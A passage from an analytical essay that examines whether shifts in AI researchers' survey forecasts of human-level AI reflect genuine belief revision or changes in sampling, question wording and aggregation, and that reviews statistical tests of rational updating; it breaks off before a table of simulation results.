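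The wait was significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks and significantly longer for none (Yuen's test). But the wait would also be about fourteen months shorter if the forecast date hadn't changed. The best-selling novel, where the wait fell by 6.1 years, is the only task for which the whole confidence interval for the drop (2.4 to 9.7 years) lies above fourteen months. Among the four occupations in the survey, the wait for a fully automated AI researcher fell by 22 years, and the wait for an automated truck driver didn't change.

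Researchers' forecasts for the broadest and most distant milestones moved decades earlier, while their forecasts for most concrete tasks stayed roughly the same, which is a little odd. Part of the explanation must be that many of the tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates could not move forward by as much.

Over the longer period, the tasks moved the other way, toward later dates. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier. If each task were independently as likely to move earlier as later, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Taken at face value, this is stronger evidence of drift than the HLMI dates provide.

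I would not take it at face value, though, because the comparison is tilted.

AI Impacts asked about every task again, including any that AI could already do, and respondents can't name a date in the past. In 2016, the median answer was that AI had an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker within three years, by 2019. Anyone answering in 2022 had to give a later date, whatever had happened in the meantime. The 2016 questionnaire had 32 tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't explain why the comparison covers only 18.

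### Counting shifts in the same direction

A natural way to look for predictable updating is to wait for a run of shifts in one direction. Suppose that each shift is equally likely to be toward earlier or later dates, whatever happened before. The chance that k shifts are all earlier is (1/2)^k, and the chance that they are all later is the same, so

P(all k shifts agree) = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

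If each shift is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all of them go in the same direction is 50% for two shifts, 25% for three, 12.5% for four, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. Getting below the usual 5% threshold therefore takes six shifts, and so seven survey rounds, or five shifts if the direction was predicted before the first one. The 50% date for HLMI has moved earlier twice, which has a 50% chance of matching in direction. If the 2024 results show another move earlier, that chance will be 25%. The FAOL date has already changed direction.

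Even the first of the two HLMI shifts is doubtful. The forecast moved by only one year between samples of 259 and 461 people, but counting the directions of the shifts gives this one the same weight as the thirteen-year shift that followed.

A longer run of shifts in the same direction would not settle whether the updating was rational either, because a martingale need not be equally likely to rise or fall. The forecaster who started at 30%, for example, was three times as likely to fall as to rise. If every shift has these odds, the chance that k shifts all go in the same direction is (3/4)^k + (1/4)^k. That is 18% for six shifts, and it takes eleven to get below 5%.

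Forecast dates also tend to move later while HLMI has not arrived, and the 2016 answers can be used to estimate roughly how far. We can treat the average 2016 curve as the forecast of one person who learned nothing in the next six years except that HLMI had not arrived. The curve reaches 10% after nine years, so at a steady pace about 7% of the probability lay before mid-2022. Removing that 7% and scaling up the rest, again using straight lines between the known points, moves the 10% date from 2025 to about 2030 and the 50% date from 2061 to about 2064. The dates in the 2022 survey were 2029 and 2060.

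The 10% date could therefore have moved four years later without any loss of confidence in AI. The 50% date moved one year earlier, but this looks more like a four-year move compared with the date a person without news would have given.

### Expectations of harm

Carlsmith's example of a person who becomes far more worried after encountering an alarming model is about the risk of catastrophe rather than dates. In a relevant ESPAI question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

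If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had affected researchers in the way Carlsmith describes, the 2023 answers should have been gloomier. Instead, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016, but many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so answers on either side of the median can change a good deal before it moves.

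Someone who saw the mean rise from 9% to 14% between 2016 and 2022 and expected it to keep rising would have been wrong. This doesn't refute Carlsmith's account of how an individual might behave, because some respondents may have become more worried while calmer new respondents joined the sample. Systems in 2023 may also not have been alarming enough to test his account.

The answers on safety research followed a third pattern. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to about 69% in 2022, then barely changed, at 70% in 2023.

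### Forecasts against outcomes

Surveys of different respondents can show errors in people's credences, even though they can't show how anyone revised them, because outcomes don't depend on who answered the survey. Once a question is settled, a rational person's credence ends at 100% or 0%. If a group's credences are sound, adding them up over a list of events should give roughly the number that happen. If many more happen, the credences were too low, and people who held them had to revise upward on average as the results came in.

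Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues made this comparison for the 2016 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 2016 answers implied that 3.92 of the milestones would be reached by January 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted two. This suggests that the respondents expected faster progress than occurred, but the evidence is weak. Even if the forecasts were sound and the milestones were independent of one another, two or fewer would be reached up to a quarter of the time.

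The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their end date in the middle of 2026, so many more forecasts can now be scored. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for all 32 tasks, and the table below shows seven of them. The two columns come from different respondents, because AI Impacts asked half of them for probabilities and half for years.

| Task | Chance within ten years | Years until an even chance |
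|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | 5.5 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 50% | 10 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 25% | 7 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | 35 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | 50 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 1% | 30 |

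The medians in the first column sum to 12.9 across all 32 tasks. The proper figure is the sum of the means, but the sum of the medians should be a fair guide. A full count of successes would need a judge for every task, and some of the definitions are very open to dispute. Even a partial count, though, is enough to give a different picture from the one Zhang and colleagues found.

People now use AI every day for eight of the tasks: translating, transcribing speech, reading text aloud, writing school essays and simple Python code, and answering three kinds of factual question. The 2016 respondents expected 3.8 of these eight by 2026. In mathematics, AI systems have gone well past the level of the Putnam competition and proved results that had been open for decades. The theorem task is more debatable, because it requires a system to routinely come up with theorems and prove them.

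Leaving that one out, AI has done nine tasks where the respondents expected 3.85. These nine were selected from what AI is good at, so comparing those two numbers proves nothing. But AI needs only four of the other 23 tasks to reach the expected total of 12.9, and those 23 include poker and the video game Angry Birds, which the respondents gave probabilities of 70% and 90%. AI is most likely to fall short on the three robotics tasks (laundry, LEGO and a 5-kilometer race), and the respondents expected only 1.4 of those to be done. The group that looked too hasty in January 2022 now looks about right or too cautious.

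Whether the respondents seem too cautious depends heavily on how AI Impacts worded the question. Respondents who gave probabilities gave 16 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years, while those who gave years did so for 28. For the school essay, the first group's 25% by 2026 was too low, but the second group's even chance by 2023 was close to the mark, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

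The later rounds have had less time to be proved wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the researchers' estimates have been too pessimistic, and gives the example of writing simple Python code. The 2022 respondents expected AI to do this around 2027 and the 2023 respondents expected it in 2025, but AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. The 2022 estimate was clearly too late, but this is only one task.

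### Why 32 tasks are not 32 tests

The forecasts could go from looking too hasty to looking too cautious in under five years because progress on the tasks is correlated. Large language models brought essays, Python code and question answering within reach at nearly the same time. A respondent's forecasts for all of these tasks would therefore have been right or wrong together, depending on whether the respondent foresaw these models.

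If the 32 outcomes were independent and the 2016 probabilities were sound, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of 2.5 around the expected 12.9. A count outside the range from 8 to 18 would be good evidence of bias. If every pair of tasks instead had a correlation of, for illustration, 0.3, the standard deviation would rise to 7.9, because the variance of the total includes a term for each of the 496 pairs and these terms would dominate. Two standard deviations above the mean would then be almost 29 tasks out of 32, so nearly any count would be compatible with sound forecasts.

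Adding tasks doesn't help much when the same advance decides the outcome of them all, just as adding respondents doesn't help much when they all react to the same news. Tasks from unrelated fields, or forecasts that fall due in different years, help more.

Forecasts for a single year can be checked soon, and two analyses of a separate survey give some idea of what they can add. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, whereas the first should have done better if forecasters generally expected progress to be too slow. In Todd's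 scoring of 18 months of progress, by contrast, nearly everyone had expected too little.

Mathematics is the most interesting case for predictable updating, because the 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT and their average forecast of how long AI would take to prove publishable theorems was still within a tenth of a year of the 2022 respondents', though with a confidence interval of more than seven years on either side. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-seller twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Within nine months of the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

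Anyone who still held the 2023 view has since had to revise it toward much earlier dates. That revision was predictable only if the evidence available in October 2023 already pointed to it, and AI's later success in mathematics can't show that on its own.

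## Changes in who answered and how the answers were combined

Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents' mean credence that HLMI would exist by 2047 rose from about 33% to 50%, and the date at which it reached 50% moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers may have changed their minds, but in 2023 AI Impacts also invited a wider set of people, offered them $50 and rearranged the questionnaire. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection and framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and warns that people who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented. Such effects can explain the shift only if they are big enough and changed between the two rounds, because an effect that made both rounds' dates ten years too early would not alter the difference between them.

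### Splitting a change in a mean

Suppose the respondents belong to two groups, A and B, and A expects HLMI earlier than B. These invented figures reproduce the rise from 33% to 50%.

| | Share of sample, 2022 | Share of sample, 2023 | Mean credence, 2022 | Mean credence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Group B | 60% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 33% | 50% |

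Write w for a group's share, m for its mean credence and M for the overall mean, with 0 for the first round and 1 for the second. M is the sum of w × m over the groups, and some rearranging gives

M₁ − M₀ = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (m₀ + m₁)/2 + Σ (m₁ − m₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2

Demographers call this the Kitagawa decomposition. The first sum, the composition effect, comes from changes in the groups' shares, and the second comes from changes in views within the groups. In the example, A's share rose by ten points and its credence was on average 20 points higher than B's, so the composition effect is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Both groups' credences rose by 15 points, which accounts for the other 15.

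"Changed views within groups" may not mean that anybody changed their mind, because group B may have had different members in 2023 than in 2022. Dividing the groups more finely, for instance by age or employer, would move some of the 15 points into the first sum. If each person were their own group, the second sum would contain only revisions, but calculating it this way requires knowing who answered both times.

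The split is exact for the mean credence in arrival by a fixed year, and for the ESPAI curve at any given year, since that curve is an average of individual curves. It is only approximate for the 50% date, which depends on how steep the curve is where it crosses 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the 20%, 50% and 80% points of the 2023 curve at 2031, 2047 and 2110. If the curve were straight between those points, five more percentage points of credence would make the 50% date less than three years earlier, while five fewer would make it about ten years later. The real curve is smooth, so the asymmetry near 2047 is milder, but composition effects expressed in years are still rough.

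A change in the median answer is harder to split between changes in who answered and changes in what people believe. If 49% of a sample say 60% and the rest say 10%, the median is 10%. When the first group grows to 51%, the median jumps to 60%, although growth from 30% to 49% would not have changed it.

### New venues, regions and newcomers

The 2022 survey invited only a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, which added noise but didn't favor any opinion. The 2023 survey added authors from four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR), who could have had different opinions.

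Changes in who answered seem to explain little of the shift in the forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who hadn't, and the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. Those who hadn't published there made up 42% of the people who opened the survey, so leaving them out would move the forecast by about 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.1 years, or five weeks. For FAOL the groups differed by 6.3 years, which by the same calculation would account for less than three years of the 48-year shift. Of the 38 milestones compared, the groups differed by more than seven months only on FAOL, telephone banking and playing all Atari games.

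The biggest demographic difference Grace and colleagues found was that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of the regional comparison (624 of 1,609 respondents). If their share had risen by ten percentage points since 2022, the mean date would have moved about 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 years earlier. A change in their share can't explain the whole shift, because it would have had to rise by 118 percentage points.

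This uses the 2023 gap, but the formula uses the average of the gaps in the two rounds. Even if the 2022 gap had been 40 years, a ten-point rise would have moved the date by only about two and a half years.

The sample also changes because the field changes. Each round draws on people who published in the previous year, so students enter, others leave for jobs where they don't publish, and the average forecast can shift without anyone revising their own. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field and HLMI forecasts, but they compared only about 208 people, divided into four groups. Judging by the spread of answers in the whole survey, the difference between two of these groups would have a standard error of roughly seven years, so the comparison could easily have missed a ten-year gap between newcomers and veterans.

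To estimate how big the effect could plausibly be, suppose newcomers made up a quarter of the 2023 sample and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the people they replaced, a gap as large as the regional one. The mean date would then be just under three years earlier. To explain all thirteen years, the same share of newcomers would have to expect HLMI 52 years earlier than the people they replaced, but the combined forecast in 2022 put the 50% date only 37 years away.

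Any enthusiasts whom ChatGPT drew into the field would have arrived too late to be invited to the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and the people invited had published in 2022, mostly in papers they had submitted months earlier.

Turnover matters more for the six years between the first two surveys. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so a large part of the 2022 sample probably wasn't publishing on it in 2016. If 60% of the sample was new and the newcomers expected HLMI ten years earlier than the people they replaced, turnover alone would have moved the date six years earlier. The date moved by only one year, so the people who stayed would have had to revise toward later dates. If the newcomers instead expected HLMI ten years later, the people who stayed would have had to revise toward earlier dates, and the small overall change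 between 2016 and 2022 is compatible with both cases.

### Who replied

The AI Impacts surveys had similar response rates, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but the similarity is a little misleading because the two surveys recruited people under different conditions. The 2022 survey was open for more than seven weeks and the 2023 survey for about two.

The payment probably differed too. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and none to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. In its account of the 2022 methods, AI Impacts mentions no payment and says that the FTX Future Fund, which had encouraged the project, went bankrupt and didn't fund it as planned. Its FAQ mentions experiments over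 the years with how much to pay. The 2022 respondents may therefore have received less, or nothing.

More people also gave up partway in 2022, when 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. This had little effect on the timing questions. Counting HLMI and FAOL answers together, AI Impacts got a usable answer from 663 of 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023, which is 90% both times, so most of the people who left early in 2022 must have left after this part of the survey.

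The people who never replied are the bigger problem. Let r be the response rate, R the respondents' mean forecast and N the mean forecast that everyone else would have given. The mean for all the people invited is rR + (1 − r)N, so

error from non-response = R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r) × (R − N)

At a 15% response rate, the published figure differs from what it would have been if everyone had responded by 85% of the gap between respondents and non-respondents. If the two groups agreed in 2022, their answers would need to have differed by about 15 years in 2023 for non-response alone to create a thirteen-year shift.

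Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in 2023. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with HLMI forecasts, but being in Asia did. Correcting for the lower response there would raise the share of Asian-educated respondents from 39% to about 46% and make the forecast date 0.8 years earlier. This correction affects the level of the 2023 forecast, but it would affect the trend only if the response pattern had been different in 2022. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison for that year.

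A demographic comparison also cannot detect whether people's views about AI affected their decision to respond. In an imaginary case where nobody changes their mind, a third of the researchers have an 80% credence in HLMI by 2047 and the other two thirds have 10%.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate of the third who expect HLMI soon | 17% | 26% |
| Response rate of the other two thirds | 17% | 10% |
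| Overall response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Mean credence among respondents | 33% | 50% |

The survey reproduces the entire shift, and the overall response rate does not reveal what happened. If the two groups are alike in age, sex, region, employer and citations, comparing those characteristics will not reveal it either. For selection to produce this shift, however, people who expected HLMI soon would have to go from being no more likely to respond than others to being more than two and a half times as likely.

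AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that strong selection of this kind is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had little to react to. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates were similar for all of them. In 2023, about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, after seeing at most three pages of questions. The 2024 survey included a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them gave reasons related to their views on AI.

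This reply mainly addresses the suspicion that people worried about extinction inflated the survey's risk figures, but parts of it also apply to dates. A small group of enthusiasts can't have caused the shift in dates. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Even if no such people had answered in 2022, and all of them were certain in 2023 that HLMI would arrive by 2047, they would have raised the mean credence only from 33% to 38%, less than a third of the actual rise.

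A slight difference in willingness to respond across thousands of people is harder to dismiss. After a year of headlines about ChatGPT, people excited by the technology may have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than people tired of hearing about it. Of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached in 2023, about 15,200 never opened the survey, so their views are unknown. AI Impacts says that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to estimate its effect. The pilot allows a cheaper check, because the paid and unpaid groups should have given different forecasts if reluctant respondents hold different views. But with perhaps a hundred replies in each group, only a large difference would be visible.

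The forecasts for individual tasks also offer some evidence against selection, since the same respondents made them. If the 2023 sample had simply contained more people who expect rapid progress, the dates for concrete tasks should also have moved substantially earlier, but they moved by only one year on average. This is only suggestive, because many of the tasks were already expected soon.

### How the questions were asked

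AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two questions ought to produce the same curve, but in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

The same thing happens with narrower questions. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median person asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that the job would be fully automatable by then. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The difference must come from the questions, because AI Impacts assigned people to them at random.

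The seventeen-year gap caused by wording is larger than the shift we are trying to explain, and it casts doubt on 2047 as a statement of what researchers believe. But it could produce a change between surveys only if the share of respondents given each format had changed, and AI Impacts divided respondents evenly in both rounds. Among the usable HLMI answers in 2023, 875 came from the first format and 837 from the second. That is about one percentage point away from an even split, which shifts the combined forecast by 0.2 years.

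Yuen's test, which found the 12.5-year drop in the wait for HLMI, provides more direct evidence. It used only people who had been asked to give years, so the shift appears within a single question format. It also used the numbers they typed in, so it didn't depend on fitting and averaging curves.

Both formats ask about time from the date of the survey, so the calendar years move with each round. The fixed-years questions referred to 2032, 2042 and 2062 in 2022, and to 2033, 2043 and 2063 a year later. People also like round numbers, and the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years. Someone who always says "twenty years" will name 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey without having reconsidered. This habit can create a trend toward later dates. It would have added about a year between 2022 and 2023, partly hiding the shift, and six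 years between 2016 and 2022.

The effect of question order is harder to assess. AI Impacts reports that it made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" in 2023. Order may matter a great deal in this survey. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimate when four particular occupations will be automated and then think of one that will be among the last. Their dates are some 70 years later than those of people asked about HLMI, and Grace and colleagues mention this sequence as one possible reason for the gap. Nobody has measured the effect of the 2023 changes, which would require giving the old and new versions to random halves of one sample.

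### Fitting and combining the curves

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This curve describes a waiting time using two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale. For someone who gives the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit well, since the curve then reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points. AI Impacts chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in probability, which treats a change from 90% to nearly 100% as a small error. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave HLMI or another milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. When the fit is bad, the poorly matched point is always the 10% or the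 90% point, never the 50% point.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. A rough check on the fixed-years answers also suggests that the choice of curve made little difference. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and a 54.6% chance within 40. A straight line between those means reaches 50% after 35 years, and the fitted curves reached it after 34.

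How the curves are combined makes a much bigger difference. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, but prefers it partly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Averaging the years directly wouldn't work, because a few people who answer "never" or "a million years" would determine the result. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to extreme opinions, but it fails on this data because many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

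Adamczewski also combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, arguing that both questions concern full automation and that the press has mostly reported the earlier of the two dates. Together, these choices put the 50% date at 2073.

| Method, 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

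That is a difference of 26 years, twice the shift between the surveys, though no respondent changed an answer. Again, this difference is in the level of the forecast rather than its change between surveys. Applying either method to both rounds would give a fair comparison, but Adamczewski analyzed only the 2023 answers, so the shift under the second method is unknown and could differ from thirteen years. Two ways of combining the same answers can shift by different amounts. Suppose five people give credences of 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 70%, with a mean of 33% and a median of 20%. If their credences change to 10%, 20%, 20%, 100% and 100%, the mean rises to 50% and the median stays at 20%. If they change instead to 20%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, the mean also rises to 50%, but the median almost triples.

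Comparing a date produced by one method with a date produced by the other would create a false trend. This could easily happen, because AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. It has now released results from the 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The 2022, 2023 and 2024 answers need to go through the same procedure before anyone counts the new results as another move toward earlier dates.

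Data handling changed in two smaller ways between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as the longest wait given by any other respondent, and in 2023 they entered it as 100 million years. This change could only make the 2023 forecast later. They also discarded a larger share of the answers on milestones as incomplete or illogical, about 8% in 2023 compared with 4% in 2022. Even if all the additional discarded answers had come from people who saw no chance of HLMI by 2047, keeping them would have lowered the 2023 mean credence by less than two percentage points.

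### Which explanations are large enough

The table shows, on a single scale, the effects that can be estimated. The first estimate uses measured differences. The estimate for the question formats assumes an even split in 2022, and the others use deliberately generous assumptions.

| Change between 2022 and 2023 | Assumption | Effect on the 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Four more venues | 42% of the sample, dates 0.25 years apart | 0.1 years |
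| More respondents educated in Asia | Share up ten points, dates 11 years apart | 1.1 years |
| Newcomers to the field | A quarter of the sample, dates 11 years apart | 2.8 years |
| Uneven split between question formats | One point from even, dates 17 years apart | 0.2 years |

If these effects all worked in the same direction, they would add up to about four years. Even that total counts some people twice, since many newcomers may also have studied in Asia. At least two thirds of the shift must have another cause.

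Selective response could be that cause, but only if people's willingness to answer had become closely tied to their views on AI within fourteen months. The changed question order could also have contributed, by an unknown amount. The remaining explanation, and the most likely main cause, is that the people AI Impacts invites really did come to expect HLMI earlier. This fits the timing of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and doesn't require any unusual behavior from the people who ignored the invitation. However, we can't tell from the 2023 data how many of the researchers who answered in 2022 would have given an earlier date in 2023, or how much earlier.

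## Tests that need the same person's answers more than once

If AI Impacts had surveyed its 2022 respondents again in 2023, it could have subtracted each person's first credence from their second. If p₁, p₂, p₃, … are one person's credences in an event in successive rounds, the revisions are r₂ = p₂ − p₁, r₃ = p₃ − p₂, and so on. Conservation of expected evidence requires every revision to have an expected value of zero, given anything the person knew before making it. An analyst can check this by looking at the average revision, whether earlier answers predict later revisions, or how much people change their minds relative to how much they learn.

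### The average revision

The simplest test averages the revisions across people, questions and rounds and compares the result with its standard error:

t = average revision / standard error of the average revision

If the true average were zero, a value above 2 or below −2 would occur only about one time in twenty. The analyst has to code every question in the same direction, for instance so that a higher credence always means faster AI progress. Otherwise, if a group was too cautious about everything, its rises on some questions could cancel out its falls on others.

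A person's revisions on one question add up to their last credence minus their first, whatever happened in between. Asking every month instead of every year therefore doesn't make drift easier to detect, but covering a longer period or more questions does.

The test is unreliable when there are few events, because the same news affects everyone's forecasts. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied about 70 fund managers whom Merrill Lynch asked every month, for up to two years, what UK inflation would be in a particular December. For six of the seven Decembers, the average forecast was consistently too high. But a single shock just before a December can make all the earlier forecasts for it wrong in the same direction, so the test has only seven observations, despite the thousands of answers. If the average forecast for each December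 was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of the seven would miss in the same direction one time in eight.

### Predicting a revision from earlier answers

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on which direction the group is drifting. The analyst regresses each revision on the one before it:

r₃ = α + β × r₂ + error

For a rational person, α and β are both zero. The test needs at least three rounds, which give two revisions per person and question. Bakhshi and colleagues derive the test from the forecast error. Once the outcome is known, the error in today's forecast equals the sum of all later revisions. If nobody can predict the error from what they know at the time, today or at any later date, then nobody can predict any single revision either.

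A positive β means that people adjust to news gradually. Suppose some news should take a researcher from 30% to 50%, but they go to 40% this year and 50% the next. Their first ten-point rise predicts the second. Nordhaus found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices.

The event must stay the same between rounds, so the test won't work on questions about inflation over the next twelve months or HLMI within the next 20 years.

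Whether the forecasts belong to individuals also matters. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects published estimates of β, most of which lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Two of the cited studies used economic growth forecasts from the same survey company, Consensus Economics. The study of the panel's combined forecasts found an average β of 0.31, while the study of individual forecasters found 0.09. The studies covered different countries and years, but one would expect a gap in this direction if a group's average catches up slowly as private information spreads, even though its members are updating properly.

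The sign of β also doesn't identify the mistake. Economists usually read a positive β as underreaction to news and a negative β as overreaction. Franses and colleagues treat each forecast as the sum of a statistical model's output and the forecaster's intuition, and show that several relationships between intuition and news produce the same β.

With only two rounds, an analyst can still regress the revision on the earlier forecast itself:

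r₂ = α + β × p₁ + error

If β is positive, people who start high tend to go higher and people who start low tend to go lower; if it is negative, they tend to move back toward the middle. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this slope to study language models, comparing the confidence a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning. The slopes were mostly positive, so reasoning tended to move the models further in the direction of their first opinion.

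A survey needs at least two rounds, but using only two is risky because news shared by respondents between the rounds can make β differ from zero even in a perfectly rational group.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something. They measure movement by the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a single revision from p to q, a little algebra gives

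(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already fixed when the person holds credence p, and a rational person's expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the product is zero. Adding up over all the rounds,

expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in p(1 − p)

If the question is eventually settled, uncertainty falls to zero and the expected movement is p₁(1 − p₁). Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Their credence starts at 25%. Half the time the first toss is tails and their credence drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

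Here are two people who each answered five times about an event that is still open.

| Credences | Squared revisions | Movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |

The first person's beliefs moved exactly as much as their gain in certainty warrants. The second person's beliefs moved three times as far and ended where they started.

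These two paths don't establish that the first person is rational or that the second isn't, because the equation holds only on average. In the coin example, no single path has a movement of 3/16. The second person may have received strong evidence that kept pointing in different directions. If the event were settled, their last revision would add 0.25, for a total of 0.75. This is three times what a rational person starting at 50% should expect, but since movement can't be negative, the average alone implies only that such a person will reach 0.75 at most a third of the time. Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that rejecting rationality at the 5% level from one settled question would require a movement of about 1.31.

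Very small movements are even weaker evidence. As a deadline approaches without HLMI arriving, a rational person's credence that it won't arrive in time might climb from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point. The movement would total only 0.005, while uncertainty would fall by 0.25.

The test therefore needs many series of answers. For each revision, the analyst subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement, then averages the results and checks whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using this test unless the movement in the whole dataset adds up to at least 3, because the usual statistical approximation can fail badly when all the revisions are tiny. A revision of 17 percentage points, the size of the shift in ESPAI's mean credence for HLMI by 2047, contributes only 0.029, so reaching 3 would take about a hundred such revisions.

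Their largest set of personal forecasts easily passes this threshold. It contains 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, and volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half.

### What each test can detect

A person who forgets all but the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they call 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Suppose each piece of evidence points the right way three times out of four, and the person answers 75% or 25% depending on the latest one. Scoring their answers against outcomes, as one can do with ESPAI, would not reveal the problem, but the movement test would, because their answers keep jumping between 25% and 75% without ever becoming more certain.

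But the movement test can miss predictable revisions, which matters a great deal for AI forecasts. Suppose a researcher's credence in HLMI by 2047 goes from 33% to 50%, 67% and 84% over four rounds. The squared revisions add up to 0.0867, and p(1 − p) falls by the same amount, from 0.2211 to 0.1344. If everyone in the panel did this on every question, an onlooker could predict every revision, but the movement test would find nothing because it measures a tendency to return toward 50%. The researcher's first revision is toward 50% and counts as excess movement, the second starts at 50% and adds none, and the third is away from 50% and exactly cancels the first.

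Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on simulated forecasters who received repeated pieces of evidence, each 75% reliable, about a yes-or-no question. The table shows how often each test rejected rationality at the 5% level with 100 independent series of forecasts.

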